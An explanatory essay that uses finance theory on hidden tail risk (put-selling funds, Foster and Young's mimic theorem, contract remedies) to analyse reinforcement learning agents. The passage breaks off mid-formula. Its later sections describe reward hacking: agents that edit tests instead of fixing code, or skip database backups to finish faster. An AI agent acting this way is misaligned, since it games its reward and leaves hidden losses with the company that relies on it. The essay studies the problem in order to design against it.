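# Can reward design stop learning agents from taking hidden tail risk?

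## What it means to sell hidden tail risk

Tail risk is a small probability of a very large loss. People and firms sell tail risk when they accept it in return for small, frequent gains. An insurer, for example, collects premiums every month and on rare occasions pays for a hurricane. Problems can arise when one party sells the risk and another bears the loss. Economists call the first party the agent and the second, which delegates the work, the principal. An investor who hands savings to a fund manager is a principal, and so is a company that lets an AI system run its servers. If the principal pays by results, an agent that sells tail risk will look skilled and be paid accordingly for as long as the disaster does not happen.

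### A fund that sells puts

The standard example is selling put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a stated date. Suppose a share index stands at 387 and an investor buys a put with a strike of 360. If the index ends at 300, the seller of the put owes the investor the difference of 60. If it ends above 360, the seller owes nothing and keeps the premium, the price the investor paid for the put. The seller holds a short position in the put, which gains when the put's value falls and loses when it rises. Selling puts with strikes well below the current index level amounts to insuring other people against a crash.

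Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, describes an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that makes only this trade. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools that give managers wide freedom in what they trade.) The fund starts with $10 million. Each month it sells puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with strikes about 7% below the market and at most three months to expiry. The number it sells depends on how much collateral the exchange requires. Lo tested the strategy on actual market prices from 1992 to 1999. The last row of the table gives the totals in dollars, as later calculated by the economics blog Econbrowser.

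| January 1992 to December 1999 | Put-selling fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| What $100 million grew to | $2.7 billion | $367 million |

The fund made money in every calendar year, and this took no skill at forecasting. Its worst stretch came in August and September 1998, when Russia's default disrupted markets worldwide, but it still finished that year up 87.3%.

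The first trade shows the danger. In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360 and collected a little over $1 million. If the index had fallen just under a fifth, to 312, by the time the puts expired, the fund would have owed its entire capital plus the premiums. In October 1987, four years before the record begins, the index lost a fifth of its value in a single day.

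An investor who sees what a fund holds can still miss this risk, as Lo's second imaginary fund shows. The fund never sells an option. It trades 500 securities, partly with borrowed money, buying more of each when the price drops and selling when the price recovers. In one week, the price of one stock falls from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. These trades reproduce the gains and losses of a short put on ten million shares with a strike of $25, though anyone reading the position reports would take them for bargain hunting.

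### When the risk counts as hidden

Hidden tail risk is tail risk that does not appear in the record of outcomes so far and is unknown to the party that would bear the loss.

An event's rarity is almost enough on its own to meet the first condition. Lo calculates that an analyst would need *p*(1 − *p*)/0.01² years of data to estimate a rare event's yearly probability *p* with a standard error of one percentage point. If the true probability is 5%, that is 475 years.

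This also distinguishes tail risk from high variance. A gamble that wins 1 with probability 99% and loses 99 otherwise has the same average as a coin toss for about 10 either way, zero, and nearly the same variance. Ten tosses of the coin make its risk obvious, but ten rounds of the other gamble show only wins about 90% of the time, and even a hundred rounds do so more than a third of the time. Tail risk also differs from bad luck because it depends on the odds beforehand rather than on a single outcome. A manager who loses heavily on a sensible bet that the client understood was unlucky. Lo's fund, by contrast, was selling tail risk throughout 1995, even though it had no losing months that year.

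The second condition matters most for the honest insurer. Reinsurers, the firms that insure other insurers against catastrophes, sell tail risk for a living, and Lo notes that they do so with full knowledge of the loss profile and the probabilities and set their reserves to match. If their shareholders know this too, nothing is hidden and there is no reason to object, even though the record of a quiet decade looks just like that of Capital Decimation Partners. The same book of policies would become hidden tail risk if the managers showed shareholders only the premium income. So the definition describes a relation between agent and principal, and nobody can apply it by looking at the position alone. (Selling crash insurance is also a harder business than insuring houses against fire. As *Risk Avoidance and Market Fragility* (2004) explains, a general market decline brings claims from large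 numbers of customers at once, and the insurer has few gains elsewhere to set against them.)

A reinsurer knows roughly how likely a loss is and how big it could get, and it seems right to count a tail risk as hidden until the principal knows that much. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) retells a Wall Street Journal account of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the best risk-adjusted record in its industry. The fund seems to have earned part of that record by selling puts on American share indices. Officials of the Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, recalled hearing that it could lose money only if the underlying shares dropped by more than 30%. The museum lost nearly $43 million. On this account, it had heard where the losses would begin, but that is less than a reinsurer knows, so the risk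 was still hidden by this standard.

An agent can sell hidden tail risk without knowing it, simply by repeating what has worked. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) distinguishes a con artist, who knows that he cannot beat the market, from an unskilled manager who sincerely believes that he can. It argues that both do best by exposing investors to a small chance of a large loss, and that investors fare equally badly with either. The definition therefore does not mention the agent's beliefs or intentions. Whether the agent knows what it is doing does matter for remedies, because the threat of a penalty will not deter an agent that sees no danger of incurring it.

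### Why the Sharpe ratio flatters the seller

Investors know that high returns can come from high risk, and they try to correct for it. The most common correction is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966. It starts from the excess return, the part of a return above that of a benchmark such as a government bond, and divides the average excess return by its standard deviation:

*S* = E[*x*] / SD[*x*]

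On this measure Lo's fund scores 1.94 a year and the S&P 500 scores 0.98, so the correction makes the put seller look twice as good as the market. *Option Strategies* reports similarly high ratios using real option prices from 1985 to 2002, up to 1.69 for selling a put and a call together. Part of the return may be fair payment for bearing an unpleasant risk. Selling puts need not be a bad bet on average, and the objection is only that the ratio doesn't show what kind of risk the seller is taking.

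Two separate things go wrong. The first would remain even with unlimited data. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which portfolio of an index and options on it has the highest possible Sharpe ratio when the person choosing it has no skill at all. Its excess return in each possible state *i* of the market is

*x*ᵢ = *x̄* + (*x̄*/*S*²)(1 − *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

where *x̄* is the average excess return, *S* the maximal ratio, *p*ᵢ the true probability of the state and *q*ᵢ the probability that market prices imply. Investors pay extra for protection against crashes, so *q*ᵢ is well above *p*ᵢ in a crash, and that is where this portfolio takes its losses. It also gives up the largest gains, because an unusually good year raises the standard deviation just as a bad one does. In one of their examples the index has a ratio of 0.631. Selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the market and 0.77 calls (the mirror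 image of puts, which pay out when the market rises) with a strike 12% above it lifts the ratio to 0.743, close to the ceiling of 0.748.

That is a modest improvement, calculated with crashes at their true frequency. The distortion is larger in short records where the crash has not happened yet. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which a manager sells one option that is unlikely to pay out and puts everything else in risk-free assets. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a positive excess return with a standard deviation of zero, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

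Economists call this the peso problem. Jezek (2009), in *Passive Investors, Active Traders and Strategic Delegation of Price Discovery*, traces the name to traders who profited steadily from the gap between Mexican and American interest rates until the peso's devaluation in 1976 wiped out their gains. Jezek also simulated managers who sell index options that expire worthless in almost 85% of years, and who close their funds after a heavy loss. The best performers among those still in business showed almost no volatility and little connection with the market, which is the record an investor would expect from a skilled manager.

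### Measures that no one can game, and why they are not enough

A better measure does exist. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, established conditions under which a measure can be proof against manipulation, and showed what form it must take. Rácz sets out their four requirements. The measure must give a single score for ranking. It must depend on percentage returns and not on the size of the fund. An uninformed manager must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, though an informed one must. And it must be consistent with the standard conditions for equilibrium in financial markets. What satisfies them is, in essence, an average of a risk-averse investor's satisfaction with each period's return:

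Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δ*t*) · ln[ (1/*T*) Σ ((1 + *r*ₜ)/(1 + *f*ₜ))^(1−ρ) ]

Here *r*ₜ is the fund's return in period *t*, *f*ₜ the risk-free return, *T* the number of periods, Δ*t* the length of each period in years, and ρ the investor's risk aversion, which users of the measure usually set between 2 and 4.

Suppose a fund beats cash by 3% in each of 95 months and then loses 90% against it in the 96th. Its annualized Sharpe ratio over the eight years is still about 0.74, higher than the 0.45 that Goetzmann and colleagues report for the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2000. With ρ = 3, the formula raises each month's relative return to the power −2 and adds up the results. The disastrous month, with a relative return of 0.1, adds 100 to the sum, while the 95 good months add about 90. The fund gets the same score as one that fell 29% behind cash every month.

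But the "manipulation-proof" guarantee covers only the expected score, averaged over outcomes with and without the crash. If the invented record ended one month earlier, before the crash, the formula would credit the fund with a steady 3% a month.

A sound performance measure does not by itself make a sound contract, because pay cannot fall as far as the score can. An analyst can write down a score as low as the formula gives, but an investor cannot collect the corresponding sum from a manager who does not have it. This floor on what the agent can lose, however large the damage, is called limited liability. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) notes that some performance measures are invulnerable to manipulation, but that managers with no superior information can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior returns. A manager who does this is a mimic, an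 agent without skill whose outcomes match those of a skilled one until the disaster occurs. The separation problem is to design pay that skilled agents accept and mimics refuse. It differs from contract alignment, which means arranging pay so that the agent gains only when the principal gains.

### The same trade in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains software, again called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent works through many episodes, each a complete attempt at some task. At every step it receives information about its situation and selects an action using a rule called its policy. The developer's code computes a numerical reward along the way or at the end, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. The aim is a policy with a high expected reward, but nobody can calculate that expectation directly, so the training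 algorithm works from the episodes it has actually run. In deployment, the developer uses the trained policy for real tasks.

Often the reward is outcome-based, meaning that the code computes it from results such as whether the program passed its tests and how long the job took. The reward does not depend on how the agent reached those results. A developer who relies on it is in much the same position as an investor who sees only monthly returns.

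An agent that maintains a company's databases might earn more reward the faster it completes each job. Backing up the data before a change takes a few minutes. If the agent skips the backup, nearly every job still succeeds and finishes sooner, but very rarely a change destroys the data and there is no copy to restore. The minutes saved are the premium, and the company is unknowingly the insurer. If no such accident occurred in training, skipping the backup earned more reward in every episode. The agent can learn to skip backups without any concept of risk, so it resembles the sincere but unskilled manager rather than the con artist. If the company had told the agent to skip backups for data the company could do without, the risk would be disclosed, like the reinsurer's.

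Reward hacking means that a learning agent gets high reward in ways its developer did not want. In the familiar cases, the reward is wrong for the individual episode. For example, an agent that should repair a program edits the tests instead, and anyone who ran the program would find it still broken. With the skipped backup, each reward is accurate because the agent did the job and did it faster. This is also reward hacking under a broad definition, but the usual fix, checking results more carefully, does not help as long as the disaster is missing from the results.

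## The proof that returns alone cannot screen out mimics

Foster and Young argued that investors who cannot spot a mimic from the returns also cannot, for the most part, write a contract that only skilled managers would want to sign. They circulated the argument in a working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game*, written in November 2007 and revised in March 2008, and published a reworked version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010. The 2010 article draws the broadest conclusion, that no way of paying managers can separate the skilled from the unskilled based on past returns alone. The March 2008 paper gives a proof that uses little more than school algebra.

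### Oz and his binary calls

The March 2008 paper opens with a man named Oz, who starts a hedge fund with $100 million. He says he will beat one-year government bonds by at least 10% a year. He charges the customary "two and twenty", which is 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the benchmark. The fund will run for five years, and investors may leave at the end of any year.

Oz then sells binary calls, options that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Each call pays $1 million if the S&P 500 gains more than a certain percentage that year. He sets the percentage so that market prices imply a 10% chance of a payout, which makes $100,000 a fair price for one call. Oz puts the investors' money and the proceeds from the calls into Treasury bills yielding 4%, and he sells only as many calls as he could pay out in full. If he sells *c* calls, he has 100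 + 0.1*c* million dollars to invest and could owe *c* million, so he sets *c* = 100 + 0.1*c*, which gives about 111 calls.

In nine years out of ten, the calls expire worthless. The $111.1 million in Treasury bills has grown to about $115.5 million, and Oz reports a return of 15.5%. He takes 4.3% of the fund in fees, and his investors earn the remaining 11.2%. In the one year in ten when the calls pay out, he owes the buyers $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million of interest.

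Oz has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of running the fund for five years without a crash. He could then close it, and nobody need ever learn what he was doing. He can expect to earn more than $19 million over those years. His expected earnings are about the same each year, because the fund's 11.2% growth almost exactly offsets the 10% risk of a crash. The fund's expected value after a year is about $104 million, roughly what Treasury bills alone would have produced. Oz's fees average about $4 million, so the investors can expect to end up about where they started.

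Lo's put seller loses money when the market crashes, whereas Oz loses money when it soars. The argument works whichever event the manager bets against, as long as the event has the right probability and somebody will pay a fair price for the bet.

### The theorem

Oz fakes one particular return, but the theorem shows that an unskilled manager can fake any record, and it gives the probability of success.

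Let *x* be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in a given year. If *x* is 1.03, a dollar in the fund ends the year worth 3% more than a dollar in the benchmark. Foster and Young call a manager unskilled if the expected value of *x* is exactly 1 every year, whatever happened in earlier years. A skilled manager has an expected value of 1 + α, where α is greater than zero. The contract may base fees on the returns of the fund and the benchmark in any way, but for now it may not impose penalties, which are payments from the manager to the investors.

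Now take any series of factors *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, none of them below 1, and write *G* for their product. The theorem in the March 2008 paper has two parts:

- A manager without skill can produce exactly this series with probability 1/*G*.
- His expected fees, divided by the expected gross return of his fund, are at least as high as those of a manager who produces the series with certainty.

The proof is simplest when the benchmark is a safe bond that turns one dollar into 1 + *r* dollars over the year. Suppose the fund starts the year with *w* dollars and the manager wants to show a factor of *x*.

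1. He picks an event that has probability 1 − 1/*x* of happening that year. For a factor of 1.03, this is about 2.9%.
2. He sells binary calls that each pay 1 + *r* dollars if the event happens. A dollar in bonds will grow to exactly that sum, so the fair price of a call today is 1 − 1/*x* dollars.
3. He puts everything into bonds and sells as many calls as the bonds can cover. If he sells *c* calls, he has *w* + *c*(1 − 1/*x*) dollars in bonds, and he needs *c* dollars. Setting the two equal gives *c* = *xw*.
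4. With probability 1/*x* the event does not happen. He keeps all the bonds, which are now worth *xw*(1 + *r*), or *x* times what the fund would have earned from bonds alone. Otherwise the buyers of the calls take everything.
5. If the fund survives, he does the same the next year with the next factor in the series. The chance of surviving every year is 1/*x*₁ × 1/*x*₂ × … × 1/*x*ₙ, which is 1/*G*.

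A manager with $100 million who wants to beat bonds by 3% would sell 103 million of these small calls at about 2.9 cents each. That brings in $3 million, which he has a 97.1% chance of keeping.

To prove the claim about fees, suppose the contract pays a total of *M* to a skilled manager who delivers the series. The mimic shows the same returns, and so collects the same *M*, with probability 1/*G*. His expected fees are therefore at least *M*/*G*. (They are higher if the contract also pays something in a crash, as Oz's management fee does.) The skilled manager's clients end up with *G* times the benchmark return, while the mimic's clients can expect only the benchmark return, so the ratio of fees to gross return is the same for both. The mimic does earn less in dollars. If the skilled manager beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, the mimic can expect at least 74% of her fees.

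The theorem also covers risky benchmarks such as a share index. For these, Foster and Young have the manager sell calls on the index, so his crash depends on how the index moves. Their argument is cleaner if the calls depend on an unrelated event and each pays out one unit of an index fund.

*The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) describes a bank trader, Mr. McCoy, who invests $500 million in the S&P 500 and sells put options on the index. Under these options, he must hand over all his shares if the index falls below a certain level by the end of the month, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. He uses the proceeds to buy about 5% more shares. If the options expire unused, he beats the market by about 5% for the year, whether it rises or falls, and receives 20% of the difference as a bonus, which is $5 million.

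### How long a mimic can last

The survival probabilities in the March 2008 paper are high for modest excess returns.

| Excess return faked each year | No crash in 5 years | No crash in 10 years | No crash in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

No unskilled manager can improve on these odds. His expected cumulative factor is 1, and a quantity that averages 1 and never falls below zero can reach *G* with a probability of at most 1/*G*. A long record of high returns is therefore evidence of skill, but the evidence builds up slowly. In Noe and Young's example, an investor starts out thinking a manager is equally likely to be talented or a mimic. The manager would have to beat the market by 8% every year for about 38 years before the investor could be 95% sure he was talented.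 Noe and Young assume that a talented manager never has a bad year, which makes talent easier to detect than it really is.

More frequent reports do not help either. A manager who must publish daily returns can fake a tiny excess return each day, and the daily chances of survival multiply to the same yearly chance.

A rule against binary calls would not stop the scheme, because a manager can approximate their payoff with ordinary options. Foster and Young describe a manager who sells a call with one strike price and buys another with a slightly higher strike. He keeps the difference between what the two calls cost if the index stays below both strikes, and loses a fixed amount if it ends above them.

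The theorem shows what a manager could do, but not how many managers do it. Foster and Young cite a 2004 finding by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik that many hedge funds that invest in shares have payoffs resembling those from selling puts on the S&P 500. Foster and Young note that this does not prove the managers intend it. Skilled managers can also use the trick to pad their returns, so a crash does not prove that a manager had no skill.

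Foster and Young's larger worry is the market as a whole. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from "lemons". Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell. In the market for fund managers, anyone can create the equivalent of a lemon at little cost, and the fund may show excellent returns for ten years. If enough mimics enter, investors may stop paying for skill.

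### Aligning interests and screening out mimics

Most proposals to reform managers' pay aim at contract alignment rather than separation, and either problem can arise without the other.

Lagziel and Lehrer (2015), in *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, give an example in which every manager is competent but the managers' interests still diverge from the client's. A client has money with two firms and promises to give new money to whichever earns more this year. Each firm can buy a bond that pays 5% for certain or a bond that pays 5.1% with probability 60% and nothing otherwise. The risky bond is worse, with an average return of about 3%. But if both firms buy the safe bond, they split the new money equally, while a firm that buys the risky bond when its rival buys the safe one wins all of it 60% of the time. Both firms therefore buy the risky bond. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the client can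 fix this for any known set of investments by making the bonus proportional to the difference between the firms' earnings, but that the only plan that works for every possible set of investments is one that ignores the results.

In the opposite case, a contract fails to keep mimics out even though the manager shares fully in gains and losses. A mimic makes fairly priced bets, so on average he neither gains nor loses by putting his own money into them. If the contract also pays him a fee when he does well, he has a reason to sign. Three common proposals have this problem in different ways.

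**Payment on the final return.** Suppose the manager is paid only at the end of the contract, according to the total return. He then can't collect bonuses for early gains that later losses wipe out. Foster and Young consider a fee of 20% of the total excess return after ten years, during which the benchmark doubles. A mimic who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of receiving 13.8% of the fund's initial value, or $13.8 million on a fund of $100 million. Otherwise he receives nothing, but the scheme costs him almost nothing to set up. His expected fee, as a share of the initial fund, is 0.4(1 − 1/*G*). This rises with *G*, so a mimic who cares only about the average outcome will want to fake much more than 3%. A cautious one will fake less, but Foster and Young expect that he will usually fake something. High returns also attract new investors, which gives him another reason to fake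 them.

Noe and Young make a similar calculation for Mr. McCoy, with a 5% chance of a crash each year. If the bank pays him every year, he collects 1% of the fund five times, as long as there is no crash. If it makes him wait five years, his excess returns compound to 28% and his bonus is 5.6% of the fund. Once the chance of a crash is included, both arrangements are worth about 4.3% of the fund to him, so a five-year delay is too short to change his mind.

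The September 2008 revision of *The Hedge Fund Game* extends the negative conclusion to high-water marks, clauses under which a manager earns a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak. Foster and Young find that these clauses do not separate the skilled from the unskilled. For example, a mimic who is only trying to beat a safe bond still earns fees, because his fund sets a new peak every year until it crashes.

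**A compulsory stake in the fund.** Investors often feel safer if the manager's own savings are in the fund. The March 2008 paper first points out that he can undo this by making the opposite bets privately, for example by buying the same kind of calls that his fund sells. But suppose the investors could prevent that. Let θ be the manager's share of the fund and *F* the total fee per dollar of outside money. All amounts here are relative to what bonds would have earned. A skilled manager who delivers the series ends up with

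θ*G* + (1 − θ)*F*

for every dollar initially in the fund, and a mimic can expect

θ + (1 − θ)*F*/*G*.

The mimic's figure is exactly 1/*G* times the skilled manager's, the same ratio as without a stake.

Suppose the manager has to own $10 million of a $100 million fund, and the fee is 20% of the excess return over ten years. A skilled manager who beats bonds by 3% a year ends up with $19.6 million. A mimic ends up with $14.6 million on average, compared with $10 million if he had kept his savings in bonds. But he also has a 26% chance of losing those savings, which might well deter someone with nothing else to live on. The proof compares average outcomes, so we can learn little from it about how many real people would take that chance.

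Foster and Young consider penalties for poor performance the best remedy in theory. A penalty only works if the manager can pay it, so they assume that he must first place the largest possible penalty, *D*, in escrow with a third party. The money earns the bond return until the contract ends, and the investors take it if the fund crashes.

A skilled manager who can deliver the series has no fear of losing the deposit. But if she had not opened the fund, she could have invested the money herself and turned *D* into *DG*. She will sign only if the fee makes up for the gain she gives up:

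*F* > *D*(*G* − 1)

Here *F* is the total fee in dollars. The mimic has no such gain to give up, but he may lose the deposit. He receives the fee with probability 1/*G* and forfeits the deposit with probability 1 − 1/*G*, so he will sign if

*F*/*G* > *D*(1 − 1/*G*)

Multiplying both sides by *G* gives *F* > *D*(*G* − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition.

At 3% a year for ten years, *G* is 1.344, so both managers need a fee of more than 0.344 times the deposit, or $6.88 million on a $20 million deposit. The skilled manager would have made $6.88 million by investing the $20 million herself. At a fee of $6.88 million, the mimic has a 74.4% chance of winning the fee and a 25.6% chance of losing the $20 million, so the expected gain and expected loss are both $5.12 million.

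Performance fees are usually a fixed percentage of the total excess return. Under such a fee, both types of manager sign when that percentage is higher than the deposit as a percentage of the fund and refuse when it is lower, regardless of the size of the excess return. With a fee of 20%, for example, both types accept a deposit of 10% of the fund and refuse one of 30%.

Foster and Young conclude that any contract with penalties that keeps out unskilled managers will also keep out all the skilled ones, provided the unskilled are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they end up with. The result depends on this assumption because the skilled manager in the proof takes no risk, while the mimic gambles with his deposit. If the fee were slightly above the threshold, a risk-averse mimic might refuse a contract that a skilled manager would accept.

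### What the skilled manager could earn elsewhere

The two conditions coincide because the proof assumes that the skilled manager could invest the escrowed money privately at the same high return she earns for clients. What she could earn this way by refusing the contract is her outside option.

If the skilled manager could earn only the bond return on her own money, the deposit would cost her nothing, so she would accept any positive fee. The mimic would still want at least $6.88 million, because his chance of losing the deposit would be the same as before. Any positive fee below that would attract her and deter him. The next table shows some intermediate cases, again for a skilled manager who earns 3% a year for clients over ten years and must deposit $20 million.

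| Excess return she can earn on her own money | Lowest fee she will accept | Lowest fee the mimic will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $6.88 million | $6.88 million |
| 2% a year | $4.38 million | $6.88 million |
| 1% a year | $2.09 million | $6.88 million |
| None | Any positive fee | $6.88 million |

Whether private saving is a realistic assumption depends on the kind of skill. Someone who is good at picking shares can presumably do it with their own money, but a trader who relies on a bank's data, staff and cheap credit may be no better than anyone else when trading from a personal account.

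If the investors let the skilled manager keep her deposit in her own fund instead of in bonds, it would no longer cost her anything, but it would also stop deterring the mimic. The deposit would become an equity stake, on which she would earn her usual return. The mimic would be making fairly priced bets with his, so it would cost him nothing on average.

Much of Foster and Young's result holds whether or not the skilled manager can save privately. Private saving does not affect the mimicking theorem, which is about the returns an unskilled manager can produce. It also does not affect the lower bound on a mimic's fees under a contract without penalties, or his expected gain when he holds a stake in the fund. Only the claim that penalties can never separate skilled managers from mimics requires the skilled manager to have a use for her money that is as good as the fund.

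Even without private saving, limited liability restricts the fees investors can offer. To keep out a risk-neutral mimic, they have to set the performance fee, as a percentage of the excess return, no higher than the manager's deposit as a percentage of the fund. A manager who wants the customary 20% on a $100 million fund would have to deposit at least $20 million. A manager with only $1 million could be offered no more than 1% on the same fund, however skilled she was. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang, 2013) takes limited liability as given and bases its contracts on the incentives of simpler contracts that limited liability rules out.

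The proof also assumes that mimicry costs nothing. If it does cost something, the fee can sometimes screen out mimics. Suppose running the fund means giving up another job worth $1 million over the ten years, and no deposit is required. A skilled manager who is sure to deliver 3% a year will accept any fee above $1 million. The mimic has only a 74.4% chance of being paid, so he wants at least $1.34 million. A fee of $1.2 million would therefore attract the skilled manager and deter the mimic. But this works only if the mimic has nearly as good a job to give up as the skilled manager does, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

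### Penalties that need no deposit

Noe and Young restate the 2010 result with an exception. They write that under limited liability no pay scheme separates talented managers from lucky ones, and that the only schemes that work inflict severe personal penalties for bad performance. These penalties differ from the ones that fail in the escrow argument because the threat of prison or lifelong disgrace does not require anyone to put money aside in advance. A skilled manager who is certain never to crash gives up nothing by accepting that threat, whatever she could earn on her own savings, while the mimic faces the full risk. So the proof that penalties cannot separate the two depends on assuming both that the manager has to fund any penalty beforehand and that the skilled manager could have earned her usual return on that money.

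In practice an employer can rarely impose so severe a penalty. Noe and Young note that the worst a firm can do under an incentive contract is to dismiss someone and withhold the bonus. A mimic who has broken no law can say afterwards that he made a reasonable bet and was unlucky. Skilled managers do sometimes fail, so a harsh enough penalty would also deter some of them.

Such a penalty also would not screen out the sincere but unskilled manager, because the mimic's condition assumes that he knows his odds. A manager who overrates himself will sign whenever a skilled one with the same savings and prospects would.

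### Getting out before the loss is complete

Another way around the result is to limit how much the mimic can lose for his investors. Kou (2015) replied to the 2010 article with a contract that has two conditions. The manager deposits cash or a stake in the fund to cover the investors' losses, and the investors have the right to be notified and to withdraw as soon as the losses reach a set limit. Kou shows that the two conditions together can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. He reports that one version, the first-loss scheme, is popular in China and has begun to appear in the United States. Lagziel and Lehrer likewise describe this as a change to Foster and Young's result, which they say assumes that investors cannot observe what managers do.

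An example shows why the right to withdraw matters so much. Take a $100 million fund with a 20% performance fee and a $10 million cash deposit, whose investors withdraw once it has lost $10 million against bonds. A mimic who wants to fake a 3% excess return in one year can now make only a fair bet that wins $3 million or loses $10 million. He loses that bet with probability 3/13, so he has a 77% chance of a $600,000 fee and a 23% chance of forfeiting his whole deposit, for an average loss of about $1.8 million. A skilled manager who earns 3% for certain still gains, because she receives $600,000 and gives up only the $300,000 she could have made by investing the deposit herself. The contract therefore deters the mimic but not the skilled manager, even though she can save privately at her full return.

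Kou's contract depends on the investors getting out in time. If the mimic sells options that can take the fund from $103 million to nothing in one step, the limit is useless, because the fund is never down by only $10 million. His chance of disaster falls back to 2.9%, and he forfeits $10 million for a loss ten times as large. On average, signing the contract leaves him about $290,000 better off. The contract works against losses that arrive gradually, or against managers whose positions the investors can value before the disaster happens. Foster and Young made a related argument in 2010, that postponed bonuses and clawbacks would not stop the gaming unless managers also disclosed their positions and strategies.

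## Which premises hold for a reinforcement learning agent

Foster and Young wrote about people who sign contracts, and a policy in training signs nothing. How much of their argument survives the change depends on which of its premises still hold. There are five to check, although the last is one that readers tend to supply for themselves:

1. An agent can buy small, steady gains by accepting rare, large losses.
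2. The agent's pay or reward depends only on the record of outcomes.
3. There is a limit to what the agent itself can lose.
4. Agents choose whether to take part.
5. The mimic acts on purpose.

The first two premises are enough to show that a mimic's record matches a skilled manager's until the crash. Foster and Young need the limit on losses to show that the mimic profits. They need voluntary participation only for the claim that a deposit large enough to keep out mimics also keeps out skilled managers.

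### Shortcuts, records and limits on loss

A fund manager can fake whatever return he likes because he can sell a bet on almost any event at a fair price. A reinforcement learning agent is limited to the shortcuts its task contains. An agent that maintains databases can skip backups, and one that schedules repairs for a power company can put off inspections, but neither can pick a figure such as 3% and produce an improvement of that size.

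There is also no market to fix how much risk these shortcuts carry for a given saving. In a fairly priced market, an unskilled manager who wants to beat bonds by 3% in a year must accept at least a 2.9% chance of failure. For the database agent, skipping the backup might carry a one-in-a-million risk to files that nobody needs, in which case the agent should skip it. The same saving might instead carry a one-in-a-hundred risk to the only copy of the payroll. Many tasks therefore let an agent gain by taking hidden tail risk, but the formula for a mimic's chance of survival, 1/*G*, does not apply to them.

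The premise about records holds by the developer's choice, since a developer can store every command an agent issues, whereas investors often cannot see what a fund is doing. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call objectives that score only the outcome "consequentialist". They contrast these with objectives that score the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. Developers will find this kind of reward hardest to give up where they most want the agent to discover new methods.

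The third premise, limited liability, holds for fund managers but in principle fails during training, because a developer can set the reward for destroying a database to −1,000,000 as easily as −1. In practice, developers often cap rewards to keep training stable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a contract as a reward structure for a human agent, and compares the cost of enforcing contracts with the engineering limits on which rewards a developer can successfully use.

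The premise holds fully once the developer has finished training the policy and deployed it. If the agent then destroys a database, the company suffers the loss, but this doesn't reduce any reward or change the policy.

### A policy cannot turn down the contract

In the escrow argument, a skilled manager may refuse the contract because she could invest the deposit herself. A policy in training has no money to invest elsewhere and cannot refuse training. The developer runs it, computes the reward and adjusts the policy. Even severe penalties cannot drive a skilled policy away, so the escrow result does not apply.

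Taking away the right to refuse also changes how much a tail seller has to earn. A mimic will sign if he expects to do better than he would with his other options, and the 74% of a skilled manager's fees that he could expect in the ten-year example is a good reason to sign. Training compares behaviors with one another, so a behavior that reliably earned 74% as much as another would become less common relative to it.

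Suppose that skipping a backup saves the database agent five minutes, and that one in every thousand jobs without a backup destroys data worth 10,000 minutes of work. Skipping backups then loses an average of ten minutes per job to save five. Suppose also that the reward counts the destroyed data in full and that accidents are as common in training as in real use. Over 100,000 jobs without backups, the agent would save 500,000 minutes and lose about a million. The training algorithm would therefore push it toward making backups without the developer needing a clever contract, even though 99.9% of the jobs without backups went well.

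It depends on both assumptions. If the developer capped the penalty at 1,000 minutes, skipping the backup would add an average penalty of one minute and still save five. If no accidents occurred during training, the agent would score five minutes better on every job it did without a backup.

The finance argument carries over to this second case. Until the disaster happens, an agent that sells tail risk has a record at least as good as a careful agent's. The problem may be worse in training than in finance. An investor who is suspicious of a perfect record can hold some money back, but a training algorithm makes no such adjustment, so a five-minute advantage on every job will keep moving the policy in the same direction.

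### Selection needs no plan

Foster and Young's proof applies to sincere managers as well as con artists, but even a sincere manager decides what to buy and sell. Training can lead a policy to sell tail risk without anything like a decision to do so.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact account of how this works. They define a trait as any property that one can score in a model's inputs and outputs, such as whether the agent skipped the backup. Let *s* be the score and let ω be the factor by which one training update changes the probability of a particular output. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

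Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

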